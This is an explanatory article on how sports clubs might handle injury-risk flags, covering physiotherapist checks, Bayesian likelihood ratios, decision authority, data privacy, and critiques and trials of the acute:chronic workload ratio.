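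The time limit follows from the training schedule. If the session starts at 10:30 and the fitness coach needs half an hour to change it, the result is due at 10:00. With fifteen minutes per player and perhaps three flags on a bad morning, the physiotherapist has to start by 9:15, so the analyst has to finish before then. Some hospitals give the first review to a remote nurse and set a time limit for confirmation. This arrangement might also suit a club with one physiotherapist for two squads.

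The club must also decide what happens if nobody responds to a flag in time. If the player trains as normal, staff can get rid of any flag by ignoring it. A light restriction until someone has seen him, such as dropping the last few sprints, seems better because it gives the head coach a reason to find the physiotherapist. If the club kept unchecked players out of training altogether, coaches would soon stop respecting the rule.

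It is better for the physiotherapist to question and examine the player, and write down a finding, before he sees which inputs raised the risk score. If the software has just shown him "low groin strength", he will probably look for a groin problem. Clinicians can be swayed by the score even without the reasons, and a finding that partly repeats the model's adds less information than it appears to. After recording his finding, he can open the model's reasons. If they point to something he missed, he adds a second entry and leaves the first unchanged.

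In a stricter version, the analyst gives the physiotherapist six names without saying which four are flagged. This adds half an hour a week, but it shows how often the same findings turn up in players without a flag. A physiotherapist who examines only flagged players might find tightness in a third of them without learning that it is just as common across the whole squad.

### How much a finding changes the risk

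Under Bayes' rule, the odds of injury after the check equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a finding appears in players who are about to get injured than in players who are not.

Among the 626 rugby flags, the odds of injury were 8 to 618. Suppose a physiotherapist examines all of these players for a finding that is present in half of those about to get injured and a tenth of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. The finding would appear in 4 of the 8 and about 62 of the 618. Of the 66 players with the finding, 4 would get injured, or about 6%, compared with 4 of the 560 without it, or about 0.7%.

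The next table applies the cost rule from the previous section to findings of different strength. As before, it assumes the response prevents half of the injuries.

| Likelihood ratio of the finding | Probability of injury | Training days worth losing, 13-day injury | Training days worth losing, 26-day injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 1.3% | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
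| 5 | 6% | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.75 | 1.5 |

A confirmed flag can therefore justify a shortened session where the flag alone could not. Justifying a full day off requires a likelihood ratio of about 6 if the injury would last 26 days, and about 14 if it would last 13.

After a negative check, a player's injury risk is still 0.7%, nearly twice the squad's average of 0.39%, and half of the injuries in the example happened to players in whom the physiotherapist found nothing. Anyone who passes the result on should therefore report it as "not confirmed" rather than "cleared".

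### Why an examination is a poor forecast

The likelihood ratio of 5 is only an illustration, and there is good reason to doubt that ordinary tests reach it. Bahr (2016), in *Why screening tests to predict injury do not work—and probably never will…*, argues that a test must pass at least three steps before anyone can rely on it to predict and prevent injuries. The first is to show a strong relationship between the test result and later injury in prospective studies. At the time, he knew of no intervention study that supported screening for injury risk.

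A risk factor that is really associated with injury may still be of little use for predicting which players will get hurt. Players who later strain a hamstring might be weaker on average than those who don't, yet most weak players will stay fit and plenty of strong ones will get hurt. When the two groups overlap this much, any cut-off misses many injuries or flags many players who would stay fit.

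Researchers used five seasons of Manchester United's preseason tests, from 2013 to 2018, to predict which of 134 players would suffer a non-contact muscle injury during the season. They had data on 138 such injuries and chose the ten most promising factors, including jump power and differences in hip rotation. Of these, only age and the number of muscle injuries in the previous three years had a statistically significant association with injury. Staff can read both in a player's file without examining him. After correction for overfitting (a model's tendency to look better on the data it learned from), the AUC was 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

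The researchers also calculated net benefit. Because players suffered such an injury in about 44% of player-seasons, giving the whole squad a prevention programme did as well as using the model to choose players, as long as staff were willing to act at a risk of about 31% or lower. The researchers concluded that it would be inappropriate to give or withhold prevention based on the model's predictions. They still considered the tests useful for detecting existing problems and for monitoring rehabilitation and performance.

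That is one test in July used to predict a whole season. Predicting from a check on the morning of a flag is easier, because a sore hamstring on Thursday is surely more relevant to Thursday's session than a strength test in July is to a match in March. How much more relevant is an open question, and a club would need to examine unflagged players too to estimate it.

The physiotherapist should check whether the player already has a problem. If he finds one, the player needs care for it, whatever the model's score was. If he finds nothing, he has little basis for endorsing or rejecting the forecast, and he shouldn't have to do either. He should record a flag as "confirmed" only if he found a problem, not because he agrees that the player is going to get injured.

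### Dividing the decision: the StARRT framework

After a finding, someone still has to decide what the player may do. A tight hamstring may rule out a sprint session, but not a walk-through of set pieces. *Strategic Assessment of Risk and Risk Tolerance (StARRT) framework for return-to-play decision-making* (Shrier, 2015) sets out a sports medicine framework for this kind of decision, revising a three-step model from 2010. The decision-maker estimates the risk of an activity and compares it with the acceptable risk. If the estimate is higher, the player should not do that activity.

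An injury occurs when the stress on a tissue exceeds what the tissue can absorb, so the risk estimate has two parts. Tissue health determines how much stress the tissue can absorb, and the planned activity largely determines how much it will face. Information about tissue health comes mainly from clinicians, and information about the activity's demands comes mainly from people who know the sport. The table applies this to the starter from the opening example, who was flagged two days before a match.

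| Part | For the flagged player | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue health | The hamstring he injured in spring, and today's examination | Doctor and physiotherapist |
| Tissue stresses | The sprints planned for Thursday, and up to 90 minutes on Saturday | Fitness coach and head coach |
| Risk tolerance | What playing or missing the match would mean for him | The player, advised by the doctor |

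Shrier describes a survey that varied one factor at a time. Clinicians read about an American football linebacker, a player who collides with others often, who had injured his shoulder. They were more willing to let him play without restriction when the injury was milder. More of them were also willing when the injured player was a kicker, who rarely makes contact and so puts less stress on the shoulder. When the linebacker was being considered for a million-dollar signing bonus, many clinicians who had held him back accepted the same risk of reinjury and let him play.

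Shrier regards this last change as legitimate because money affects the athlete's overall well-being. In his example, a clinician normally accepts a 10% added risk of a second knee injury. If the risk is 15% and the athlete would miss the Olympics, the clinician may fear that the athlete will become depressed and raise the limit to 20%. For a 14-year-old who plays basketball at school, the limit might stay at 10%. Shrier requires the tolerance to relate to the patient's well-being and be consistent with society's values. A club's need for three points therefore doesn't in itself justify accepting more risk, though the player's own wish to play in a final can.

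Most decisions involve several possible harms. Shrier's hypothetical clinician assesses the risks of seven outcomes after a knee injury and finds six acceptable but one, short-term disability, too high. The athlete does not return to play, because one unacceptable risk is enough to rule it out. This rule is useful because averaging the risks could hide a worrying risk of joint damage over ten years behind a low risk of a strain this week.

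The framework was designed for injured athletes, but it also works for flags if the doctor adds only information the model did not have, such as today's examination or details of the session. If he starts from a score that already includes injury history and adds risk because the player hurt his hamstring in spring, he counts the same injury twice.

### Who decides when they disagree

Shrier writes that a clinician, an athlete, a judge or a group sharing the decision could all use StARRT, so the framework does not determine who has the authority to decide. Clubs can choose among three basic arrangements, but each gives someone an uncomfortable amount of power.

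Under a medical veto, the doctor can keep a player out and nobody at the club can overrule him. This protects the player's long-term interests, which the coach has little reason to consider. According to *Evaluating rehabilitation and return to play procedures in male professional football* (Dixon, Alexander and Harper, 2025), head coaches reportedly stay in the job for less than 16 months on average, while arthritis after a knee injury can take decades to develop. But the doctor may restrict too many players, because people will blame him much more readily for an injury than for a match lost without the striker. He also can't use the veto freely if the head coach can have him dismissed, so a club that wants a real veto should have someone other than the head coach decide his appointment, pay and appraisal. Rugby goes further by using an independent match-day doctor for head impacts.

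If the coach has the final say after hearing medical advice, decisions are quick and one person answers for them. The coach also knows best what the session will demand. But he benefits when a player whose fitness is in doubt plays, while the player bears most of the harm. At the English Championship club that Odetoyinbo and McKay followed, medical and sports science staff said coaches' interventions after bad results led to departures from what the group had agreed, and they believed this contributed to further injuries. These staff had an interest in the dispute, and the researchers did not interview the coaches, so this is weak evidence about the injuries and better evidence about how coaches use their authority under pressure.

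A shared decision includes the athlete, who has the strongest claim to a say because it is his body. This suits the question of how much risk to accept particularly well, since only he knows how much the match matters to him. But he is also under pressure, much of it from himself, and may fear losing his place in the team. *A commentary of factors related to player availability* notes that players and coaches often agree little about return to play. Without a rule for settling disagreements, whoever has the most power will usually make the decision, and in a football club that tends to be the head coach.

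Who has the last word should probably depend on the result of the physiotherapist's check. If the physiotherapist confirms the flag, the doctor should be able to set a minimum restriction that the coach cannot lift, because the risk may be around 6% and the dispute is then about tissue health, which the doctor knows most about. If the check finds nothing, the coach can decide after hearing the player. The risk in the example is then 0.7%, and a veto would be hard to defend when a rugby player accepts a risk of roughly 1.7% in every full match. In both cases, the player should be able to ask for an easier session without losing his place.

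### Communication and injuries in UEFA's clubs

No study mentioned here compares the three arrangements directly. The closest evidence comes from UEFA's Elite Club Injury Study, which has tracked injuries in men's professional football since 2001. In two of its substudies, club medical staff reported how well people in their club communicated, and researchers compared their answers with injury records.

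The earlier study covered 36 clubs in 17 countries from 2012 to 2016. Where medical staff rated communication with the head coach as poor, 82% of players were available for matches, compared with 88% elsewhere. Attendance at training was 76% compared with 83%, and the injury burden (days lost per 1,000 hours of play and training) was about 50% higher. Only about a tenth of the teams were in the poor group. Staff also gave their ratings after the season, so a doctor who had just been through a year of injuries may have remembered the communication as worse than it was. The researchers say that injuries may damage communication, rather than the reverse.

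Ekstrand and colleagues (2025) returned to the question in a study of hamstring injuries at 14 clubs from 2019/20 to 2022/23. This time, they found a link between injury burden and communication with the performance staff, who plan and monitor training, but none for communication with the head coach (p = 0.769). For each extra point out of ten that a club's chief medical officer gave communication with the performance staff, the hamstring burden was 4.1 days per 1,000 hours lower. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.2 days to almost zero, and the officers rated all four seasons from memory in early 2023. In the club season with the highest burden, 91 days, that club's officer rated communication with the head coach ten out of ten.

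In a simple comparison, seasons in which medical staff helped manage players' workload had 12 fewer days lost per 1,000 hours than other seasons, but after adjustment for differences between clubs, they had 18 more. Clubs that always involved medical staff averaged 19.6 days and the rest 37.3, but clubs that involved them only in some seasons did worse in those seasons. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest that occasional involvement may go with poor collaboration, or that clubs call in the doctors when hamstring injuries are already rising. If the second explanation is right, the effect of involving doctors can't be inferred from the 18 extra days.

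These studies give reasonable support for an established channel between medical and performance staff, since flags have to pass between them. They do not show that better communication prevents injuries, and they offer even less evidence about vetoes. At the Championship club, player availability rose and fell with the number of formal meetings (a correlation of 0.46) but not with informal exchanges (0.1). These figures come from 14 fortnightly readings at one club, and crowded fixtures reduced both meetings and availability. Still, they give a weak reason not to rely on informal conversations to pass on flags.

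A written channel probably matters most when staff change. *Changes in head staff members in male elite-level football teams*, another UEFA substudy, describes the team doctor as central to passing medical information to the head coach, and notes that trust takes time to build after a change. Head coaches leave so often that at many clubs the people using the protocol will barely know each other.

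### What the coach may see

A coach needs to know what the player can do, for how long, and when someone will reassess him. "No sprinting today, full passing drills, review at nine tomorrow" is enough to plan a session. The coach does not need the risk score, the examination findings or the player's remark that he has slept badly since his marriage broke down. The fitness coach may need slightly more, such as which movements to avoid, because he has to design alternative exercises.

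Sharing too little is also a risk. One player in the women's rugby study started a game with the wrong leg strapped because nobody had written down which leg was injured. The decision to share each item should depend on whether knowing it would lead the recipient to do something different for the player's benefit.

Even a restriction given without a medical explanation reveals something about a player's health, and a season's worth of them amounts to a health record. Palermi and colleagues warn that clubs could misuse risk scores in decisions about selection and contracts. This would be unfair, and also statistically unsound because so few flags precede an injury. It would also damage any model that uses questionnaires, because players who think an honest answer may reduce their next contract have a strong reason to say they feel well when they don't.

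The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection. Its recitals count information about disease risk as health data, so an injury-risk score may well qualify. A player's consent is a weak legal basis for a club to use the score, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. The club therefore needs another legal basis, such as preventive or occupational medicine under professional secrecy, but it would be hard to justify using the score in a transfer negotiation on that basis.

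Players' unions can bargain for clearer rules. The 2017 collective agreement between the National Basketball Association and its players' union prohibits teams from using data from wearable devices in contract negotiations, with fines of up to $250,000. Such a clause would less clearly cover a score that combines wearable data with medical tests, so a newer agreement should name risk scores explicitly.

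Asking players is still worthwhile, even where consent is not the legal basis. They should know what goes into the score, who sees it and how long the club keeps it, and they should be able to say whether they want to hear about their own flags. Their preferences may differ widely. In a survey at the 2022 European Athletics Championships, athletes, coaches and health professionals rated their interest in injury prediction at 85 out of 100 on average. They rated the stress that such information might cause at 41 on average, with large differences between individuals. Only 54 of the 2,410 people registered answered, and they were probably the most interested. A club can ask its own 25 players in an afternoon before the season starts, when no one has been flagged yet.

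## Reducing workload after a confirmed flag

Suppose the physiotherapist has examined the flagged starter and found a tight hamstring. The fitness coach now has about half an hour to plan a session based on that finding. He can change several things, some with much greater drawbacks for the player than others. The drawbacks below are rough estimates for a professional footballer.

| Change | What the player gives up | Rough cost |
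|---|---|---|
| Added strength work | Ten or fifteen minutes of his own time | No team training |
| Less high-speed running | The last sprints of the session | A twentieth to a tenth of a day |
| No contact | Tackles, duels and some set pieces | A tenth to a quarter of a day |
| Lower volume | Up to half of the session | A quarter to half a day |
| A recovery day | The whole session | One day |
| Fewer match minutes | Playing time, and perhaps his place | More than a training day |

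The coach should start at the top and go only as far down as the finding justifies. In the earlier example, a positive finding raised the risk of injury to 6%, so a response that prevented half of the injuries was worth 0.4 to 0.8 of a training day. That justifies a shorter session but not a missed match. The change should also fit the finding, since a tight hamstring is a reason to cut sprints, and a sore shoulder is a reason to avoid contact but not to stop running.

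Added strength work has the best evidence, but that evidence is for routines that whole squads follow for months. *Yeah, I Mean, You're Going to Handball*, a study of what young handball players and their coaches think of prevention training, cites reviews in which exercise programmes cut injuries among adolescents in team sports by about 40%. *Impact of the 'FUNBALL' Programme on Severe Injuries* (Obërtinca, Meha and colleagues, 2025) recommends at least two sessions a week for young footballers. This evidence is no reason to think that an exercise on Thursday protects a hamstring on Saturday, and hard hamstring work two days before a match may make the player sore. But teams rarely complete such programmes outside studies, so a flag is a good occasion to ask whether the player has been doing the exercises.

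### Predictors and causes

In the Irish rugby and Manchester United data, the strongest model inputs were match day, age and past injuries. A club can change only match day, by leaving the player out, so a ranking of inputs may not show staff what to change.

A coach can change a player's workload, but that doesn't make workload a cause of injury. For example, players who feel a hamstring tightening might stop sprinting in the days before it tears. A model trained on their data could correctly predict injury from low sprint distance, but a coach who responded by ordering more sprints would be making players with tight hamstrings sprint.

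*Acute:chronic workload ratio and load management for team sports* (Ding, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of reverse causation as a central problem in workload research. Some researchers have tried to avoid it by discarding data from the three or seven days before an injury, but nobody knows how long before an injury players start to adjust their training.

*Acute:Chronic Workload Ratio* (2020) points out that anyone who advises changing a predictor to prevent injuries is assuming that the predictor causes them. A club can use a predictor to choose whom to examine even if it doesn't cause injuries, but to choose what to change, the club needs evidence that the change itself helps.

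### The ratio, worked out for one player

Clubs most often measure such changes with the acute:chronic workload ratio. It divides an athlete's workload over the last week (acute) by his average weekly workload over a longer period, usually four weeks (chronic). The idea is that recent training tires an athlete and longer-term training prepares him, so a high ratio means he is doing more than he is ready for.

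Here are four weeks of running for an invented footballer who is building up after a break.

| Week | Distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24,000 m |
| 2 | 26,000 m |
| 3 | 28,000 m |
| 4 | 30,000 m |

The four-week average is 27,000 m, so his ratio at the end of week 4 is 30,000 / 27,000, or 1.11. This version is called "coupled" because the latest week counts in both the numerator and the denominator. The uncoupled version compares week 4 with the average of the three weeks before it, 26,000 m, and gives 1.15. Staff can calculate the same ratio from sprints, contacts or internal workload. A common measure of internal workload is the session's length in minutes multiplied by the player's rating of how hard it was, so a 90-minute session rated 6 out of 10 counts as 540 units.

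Clubs usually treat an acute:chronic workload ratio between 0.8 and 1.3 as safe and one above 1.5 as dangerous. Wang, Trejo Vargas and colleagues (2019) note that the International Olympic Committee recommended the ratio and published thresholds for it, which helps explain why those thresholds are so widely used.

*Wearable Technology and Analytics as a Complementary Toolkit to Optimize Workload* (Seshadri, Thom and colleagues, 2021) describes the study of cricket fast bowlers that produced the 1.5 figure. Bowlers with a ratio below 0.99 had a 4% chance of injury in the following week, and those above 1.5 had two to four times that risk. At least 84% of bowlers above 1.5 would therefore avoid injury that week. Because this evidence comes from one group of athletes in one sport, using 1.5 as a limit for a winger or a prop forward is a convention, as are the 0.8 and 1.3 figures and the choice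 of seven and 28 days.

Even that review, co-written by Tim Gabbett, the ratio's best-known advocate, recommends against judging injury risk by any single variable, including the ratio.

### What the critics found

Impellizzeri, Woodcock and colleagues (2020), in *What Role Do Chronic Workloads Play*, tested the idea behind the ratio on three seasons of data from an Italian top-division football club, covering 34 players, 1,919 player-weeks and 70 non-contact injuries. If chronic workload measures how well prepared a player is, replacing it with a meaningless number should remove the ratio's link with injury.

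The ratio of a player's weekly workload to their chronic (monthly) workload was still associated with injury when the chronic workload was replaced with a number that wasn't specific to the player. Each increase of 1 in the real ratio multiplied the odds of injury by 2.45 (95% interval 1.28 to 4.71). When every player's weekly workload was divided by the squad average of 1,510 instead, the factor was 1.95 (1.08 to 3.52). When players were given random chronic workloads with the same average and spread as the real ones, the factor averaged 1.53.

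Part of the explanation is a change of units. If each extra metre of running multiplies the odds of injury by 1.001, each extra kilometre multiplies them by about 2.7, which is the same finding but looks more impressive. Dividing a week's workload by a chronic workload of about 1,500 has a similar effect, because an increase of 1 in the ratio then represents about 1,500 units of work. A player at his normal workload would have to double it to produce that increase, which hardly ever happens.

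The ratio's forecasts were also poor, with an AUC of 0.574, compared with 0.544 for the week's workload alone and 0.5 for guessing.

| Ratio | Player-weeks | Injuries | Share injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.87 | 285 | 4 | 1.4% |
| 0.88 to 1.02 | 688 | 24 | 3.5% |
| 1.03 to 1.17 | 664 | 28 | 4.2% |
| Above 1.17 | 282 | 14 | 5.0% |

The risk rises with the ratio, but 52 of the 70 injuries happened at ratios between 0.88 and 1.17, inside the supposedly safe range, and 95% of the player-weeks in the top group passed without an injury. The low figure in the first row does not prove that light weeks protect players, since those who train less have less time to get hurt.

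Impellizzeri and colleagues want sport to drop the ratio. One dataset from one club is a narrow basis for that, but a simulation that Seshadri and colleagues describe supports them. In it, the chance of injury depended only on the workload of the session itself, not on the ratio, yet over 1,000 simulated player-seasons there was still a statistically significant link between injury and ratios outside 0.8 to 1.3. *A new statistical approach to training load and injury risk* adds that researchers can calculate the ratio in so many ways that some will show a link by chance, and that the ratio doesn't work when a player's workload is zero.

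Ding and colleagues reach a milder verdict. They would keep the ratio as a prompt to look at a player more closely, but would not let it decide whether he trains. They pooled 16 studies with 797 athletes and found a small to moderate link between a high ratio and injury (a standardised effect of 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.54). Results varied greatly between studies, and the link was close to zero (0.01) for injuries that cost an athlete playing time. It was about as strong for contact injuries (0.54) as for non-contact ones (0.55). If the ratio measures how well prepared a muscle is, we would expect a weaker link for contact injuries, because most collisions have little to do with muscle preparation. A simpler explanation for part of the link is that players with a high ratio spent more time on the pitch that week.

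### What happened when coaches used it

Only an experiment can show whether managing workload by the acute:chronic workload ratio prevents injuries. Dalen-Lorentsen, Bjørneboe and colleagues (2020) ran the first one, with 482 players from 34 elite youth football teams of both sexes in Norway, and reported it in *Does load management using the acute:chronic workload ratio prevent health problems?* They randomised whole teams so that players in the same squad would follow the same rules. Coaches of 18 teams planned a ten-month season by the ratio, and coaches of the other 16 planned as usual.

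Each Sunday evening, the coaches in the first group entered the next week's plan for every player. The software calculated the ratio each plan would produce and warned the coach if it was below 0.8 or above 1.5. Once a month, players in both groups reported any injury, illness or complaint from the past seven days, whether or not it had stopped them from playing.

| | Ratio group | Control group | Relative risk (95% interval) |
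|---|---|---|---|
| Any health problem | 65.7% | 63.8% | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.12) |
| Substantial health problem | 31.1% | 35.3% | 0.88 (0.72 to 1.06) |

The ratio made no detectable difference to players' health problems. The interval for health problems of any kind rules out a reduction of more than about 9%. The interval for substantial problems, which clearly reduced a player's training or performance, runs from a 28% reduction to a small increase.

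The trial had weaknesses. Nine teams dropped out soon after randomisation, seven of them from the ratio group, and four of those seven said they would rather have been in the control group. Eight of the 11 coaches who stayed answered a survey about the method, and only five of them said they had used it every week. The software counted sessions that players forgot to report as zero, which made their workload look lower than it was. Because the control teams did not record their workload, nobody can tell whether the two groups trained differently.

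The result is therefore evidence that giving coaches a ratio and a range does not reduce injuries. It is weaker evidence on whether it helps when a physiotherapist finds a tender hamstring and removes sprints from the athlete's training. In a summary for the Norwegian website klokavskade.no, the researchers advise practitioners not to abandon load management, because its main purpose has always been to improve performance. They instead recommend progressive overload, raising the workload gradually as the athlete adapts.

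Hagum, Tønnessen and colleagues (2023) tried roughly that in a later trial, *The effect of progressive and individualised sport-specific training*. They randomised 42 young Norwegian footballers and handball players who were about to start at sports academy high schools. Over the eight weeks of the summer holiday, one group got an individual training plan each week and a phone call to adjust it, while the other trained as usual. The group with plans trained 10.7 hours a week, compared with 7.8 for the others. In the first 12 weeks of school, an average of 11% of the group with plans reported an injury each week, compared with 19% of the others.

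The trial included only about 30 athletes, and its statistical test treated their 375 weekly reports as independent, so the reported p-value of 0.031 makes the result look more certain than it is. The group with plans also did more injury-prevention exercises over the summer. Still, the athletes who had fewer injuries had done more work beforehand, and a protocol that only cuts workload ignores the possibility that this work helped protect them.

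*Adaptive training load optimization for sprinters via offline reinforcement learning* compared sprinters who followed an AI system's training recommendations with a control group. The guided sprinters spent fewer days with a workload ratio outside 0.8 to 1.3, but they had five injuries against the control group's four, over 4,900 athlete-days each. Nine injuries are too few to show a difference in either direction, so the study doesn't show that keeping the ratio in range prevents injuries.

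None of these studies tested what an escalation protocol prescribes, which is a short cut in workload for one player with a confirmed flag.

### Resting players in the NBA

The most public argument about rest is over American basketball teams holding healthy stars out of games to protect them. In January 2024, the National Basketball Association (NBA) sent its teams a report it had commissioned, based on ten seasons of data. The analysts found no sign that players who missed games for rest, or who had longer breaks between games, were less likely to get injured later in the season. They also found no higher injury rate during or after crowded parts of the schedule. The league had an interest in these findings because spectators and broadcasters pay to see the stars, and it had just begun requiring players to play 65 games to be eligible for most major awards.

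Even a disinterested analyst would struggle to tell from such data whether rest prevents injuries, because teams don't choose at random whom to rest. Suppose players with sore knees have an 8% risk of injury over the next few weeks and everyone else has 2%. If resting the players with sore knees lowers their risk to 6%, it prevents a quarter of their injuries, but the rested players still get injured three times as often as the others. An analyst could correct for this if he knew which players had sore knees, but the public reason for an absence is unreliable. The league can fine a team for resting a healthy star, so the team has a motive to report a minor injury instead.

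Randomising would solve the problem, but few coaches would let chance decide whether their best player plays. *Sure Steps*, a review of injury prevention in basketball, found no intervention study in which controlling workload had reduced injuries. A trial would also need about 750 confirmed flags in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a workload cut that halves a 6% risk. In the earlier rugby example, the four Irish provinces together had 66 confirmed flags in nine months, so they would need more than 20 seasons to reach that total.

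### How a cut can do harm

The assumption that a cut prevents half of the injuries now looks too generous. The table shows the most training days a response should take from a player at 6% risk if it prevents fewer than half. The 28% is the largest reduction in substantial problems consistent with the Norwegian trial's results, and it is only a guide because the trial tested a different kind of intervention.

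| Share of injuries prevented | 13-day injury | 26-day injury |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 days | 0.8 days |
| 28% | 0.2 days | 0.4 days |
| 10% | 0.1 days | 0.2 days |

At 10%, even a confirmed flag justifies little more than leaving out some sprints. This counts only the training the player misses, not any effect on his later risk of injury.

According to *A new conceptual framework for managing hamstring injury risk in soccer*, Gabbett argues that a high chronic workload, meaning hard training built up over time, protects athletes, while sudden jumps in workload endanger them. Observational studies fit this fairly well. *Predictive Utility of the Functional Movement Screen and Y-Balance Test* describes a research synthesis in which injuries mostly rose with recent workload and fell with long-term workload, and *Injury incidence in male elite youth football players* suggests that players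 may be at higher risk when their average workload is low or rising. But the critics' complaint about causation also applies to the claim that a high chronic workload is protective. Robust players can train more because they don't get hurt, so a high long-term workload may be partly a sign of robustness.

Still, even a small harm can matter, because most restricted players would not have been injured anyway. Of the 66 players with confirmed flags in the rugby example, four would get hurt. If cutting their workload prevents 10% of those injuries, restricting all 66 avoids 0.4 injuries. A 0.6 percentage point increase in each player's later risk would cancel that benefit.

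This is probably most likely to happen with sprinting. A cautious coach removes sprints first, so a player who has not run near his top speed for ten days may next do so when he suddenly has to chase a through ball in Saturday's match. The top-speed pattern in the Irish rugby data fits this worry but does not prove it.

The player may also lose his place. If a reserve misses Thursday's practice, someone else may start on Saturday and keep the position for a month, which gives the reserve a reason to hide his next sore muscle.

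### A worked example

The footballer from the ratio example is in week 4. He runs 4,500 m on Monday and 6,000 m on Tuesday, and has Wednesday off. He is due to run 6,000 m on Thursday and 3,000 m on Friday, then play a full match of about 10,500 m on Saturday. On Thursday morning the model flags him. The club has three restrictions available.

- Mild: he leaves out the last sprints on Thursday and the jogging between them, 600 m in all, and plays the full match.
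- Moderate: he does half of Thursday's session without high-speed running, trains on Friday, and plays about 60 minutes.
- Full: he does not train or play until Monday.

The last column of the table assumes that he goes straight back to a normal week of 30,000 m.

| Restriction | Distance in week 4 | Ratio, end of week 4 | Ratio a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 m | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Mild | 29,400 m | 1.09 | 1.06 |
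| Moderate | 23,500 m | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Full | 10,500 m | 0.47 | 1.27 |

How much the mild restriction changes the ratio depends on what the club measures. If the player normally sprints 500 m a week and the restriction removes 150 m, his ratio for sprint distance would fall to 0.76, below the conventional range, while his ratio for total distance would stay within it at 1.09.

After the full restriction and a normal week, the ratio is 1.27, just inside the range of 0.8 to 1.3. The uncoupled formula gives 1.40 for the same training, which is above the range. If he also misses all of week 5 and then returns to 30,000 m, the coupled ratio reaches 1.75. A few days of rest are fairly easy to absorb, but ten days create the kind of jump in load that the restriction was meant to prevent.

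The right restriction depends on what the check found. If the result is uncertain, the mild restriction is enough. If the physiotherapist has confirmed a tight hamstring, the first half of the moderate restriction is reasonable on Thursday. The 60-minute limit for Saturday's match can wait until someone has examined the player again on Friday, because setting it on Thursday morning would ignore anything learned over the next day. The full restriction makes sense only if the examination suggests he is already injured, in which case he needs a diagnosis and a rehabilitation plan.

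Suppose he did need the full restriction and felt fine by Monday. A graded return might look like this.

| Day | Session | Distance | Fastest running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alone with the physiotherapist | 3,000 m | 70% of top speed |
| Tuesday | Part of team training | 4,500 m | 80% |
| Thursday | Most of team training | 5,000 m | 90%, then two or three sprints near top speed |
| Friday | Normal light session | 3,000 m | As the team |
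| Saturday | About 60 minutes of the match | 7,000 m | No limit |

He moves to the next step only if he had no symptoms during the session or the next morning. These percentages and distances are invented, and a physiotherapist would adapt them. Most importantly, he sprints near his top speed under supervision on Thursday, before he has to do it in a match.

The ratio is a poor guide to this return because each lighter week lowers the average that the next week is compared with. It is 1.03 after the graded week, but rises to 1.32 when he goes back to 30,000 m the following week. If he had skipped the graded week, it would have risen only to 1.27.

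A strict limit of 1.3 makes little sense after the longer absence. It would allow him 18,500 m in his first week back but only about 14,000 m in his second, because the last full week before his absence has dropped out of the average. The common convention of limiting weekly changes to about 10% works no better. Starting from the 10,500 m of his restricted week, he would need about eleven weeks to get back to 30,000 m after missing two training sessions and a match. Staff can use either rule to notice an unusual jump, but they should plan the return around symptoms and speed.

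### What to fix in advance

A protocol should settle in advance the points that people would otherwise argue about. The defaults below are conventions that a club can adopt or change, and no trial supports the numbers.

| Point to fix | Possible default |
|---|---|
| Cut after an uncertain check | No running near top speed, and about 10% less distance |
| Cut after a confirmed flag | Half of the next session, without sprints |
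| Maximum length | Three days |
| Who may exceed the cut or its length | The doctor, after a new examination and with a written reason |
| Condition for playing without limits again | One supervised session with sprints near top speed |

The maximum length is the most important of these. Extending a restriction is the safe choice for whoever signs it, so restrictions should expire automatically unless the doctor renews them. How long to monitor the player is a separate decision, and staff can keep watching him closely after he returns to full training.

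The protocol should let the fitness coach choose the drills, because the coach knows which ones limit the strain on a hamstring and still let the player practise with the team. It also shouldn't set a percentage for match minutes before the season, because the right amount depends on the examination before the match, how much the match means to the player, and who else is fit.

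## Monitoring windows and closing a flag

A restriction should expire after three days unless the doctor renews it. The flag should stay open after that, because someone still has to check whether the player has recovered. The club shouldn't stop monitoring him just because his score drops below the threshold, since cutting his workload can lower the score even if his hamstring is no better.

### How long to watch

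The club chooses the monitoring window, which need not match the model's prediction horizon, the period its risk score covers. If the horizon is one session and the physiotherapist found nothing wrong, he can stop monitoring once the player has trained and woken up the next morning without symptoms. If the horizon is seven days, he has a reason to keep asking about symptoms for a week. If he found a tight hamstring, the horizon matters much less, because the muscle may take longer to recover than the period the score covers.

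For some models, it makes more sense to count the monitoring window in sessions than in days. Leckey and colleagues made no predictions for rest days because players had no recorded injuries on days without training or a match. If a club with such a model opens a two-day window before a free weekend, the window will end with no new score and no test of the muscle.

The window also has to be long enough for the signs to change. A sleep rating can recover overnight, soreness after hard running usually takes a few days to fade, and lost strength may take weeks to return. Running averages are designed to change slowly. In an exponentially weighted average, which gives recent days more weight, the usual formula leaves a hard session with 42% of its original weight after three days in a seven-day average, and 81% in a 28-day one. A score built mostly on 28-day averages will therefore barely change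 by day 3, whatever has happened to the player.

Staff should reassess the player just before any decision that depends on his condition. If the squad flies to an away match at noon on Friday, staff need to see him that morning, while the coach can still take someone else. If a muscle needs five days to recover and they won't have passed by then, staff decide about the match on what they know and keep monitoring him afterwards.

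### Models that give risk over time

Survival models, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event, can help a team choose a monitoring window because they estimate how risk builds up over a period. A next-session classifier is little help here because it produces one number for one session. Suppose two players each have a 4% risk of injury over the next week. If three of the first player's four percentage points fall in the first two days, watching him closely for those two days covers most of his risk. If the second player's risk is spread evenly, he needs close watching all week.

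Catterall, Midoglu and Lynch (2026) built a model of this kind in *Time-to-Injury Forecasting in Elite Female Football*, using two seasons of data on 37 Norwegian players, who had 43 injuries. The model used the previous 21 days to estimate risk over the next seven. Its concordance index was 0.762, so it ranked about 76% of comparable pairs correctly, where guessing would rank 50%. The index fell to 0.660 when they filled gaps in the data by a different method, and 15 players were missing about half of their training-day data. When they tested the model on each player in turn after training it on the others, the index ranged from nearly perfect (0.974) to poor. A good ranking also doesn't show that the predicted risk peaks on the right day, which a club would need to know to set a monitoring window. They recommend a test in which data arrive gradually, as they would at a club, but have not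 run one.

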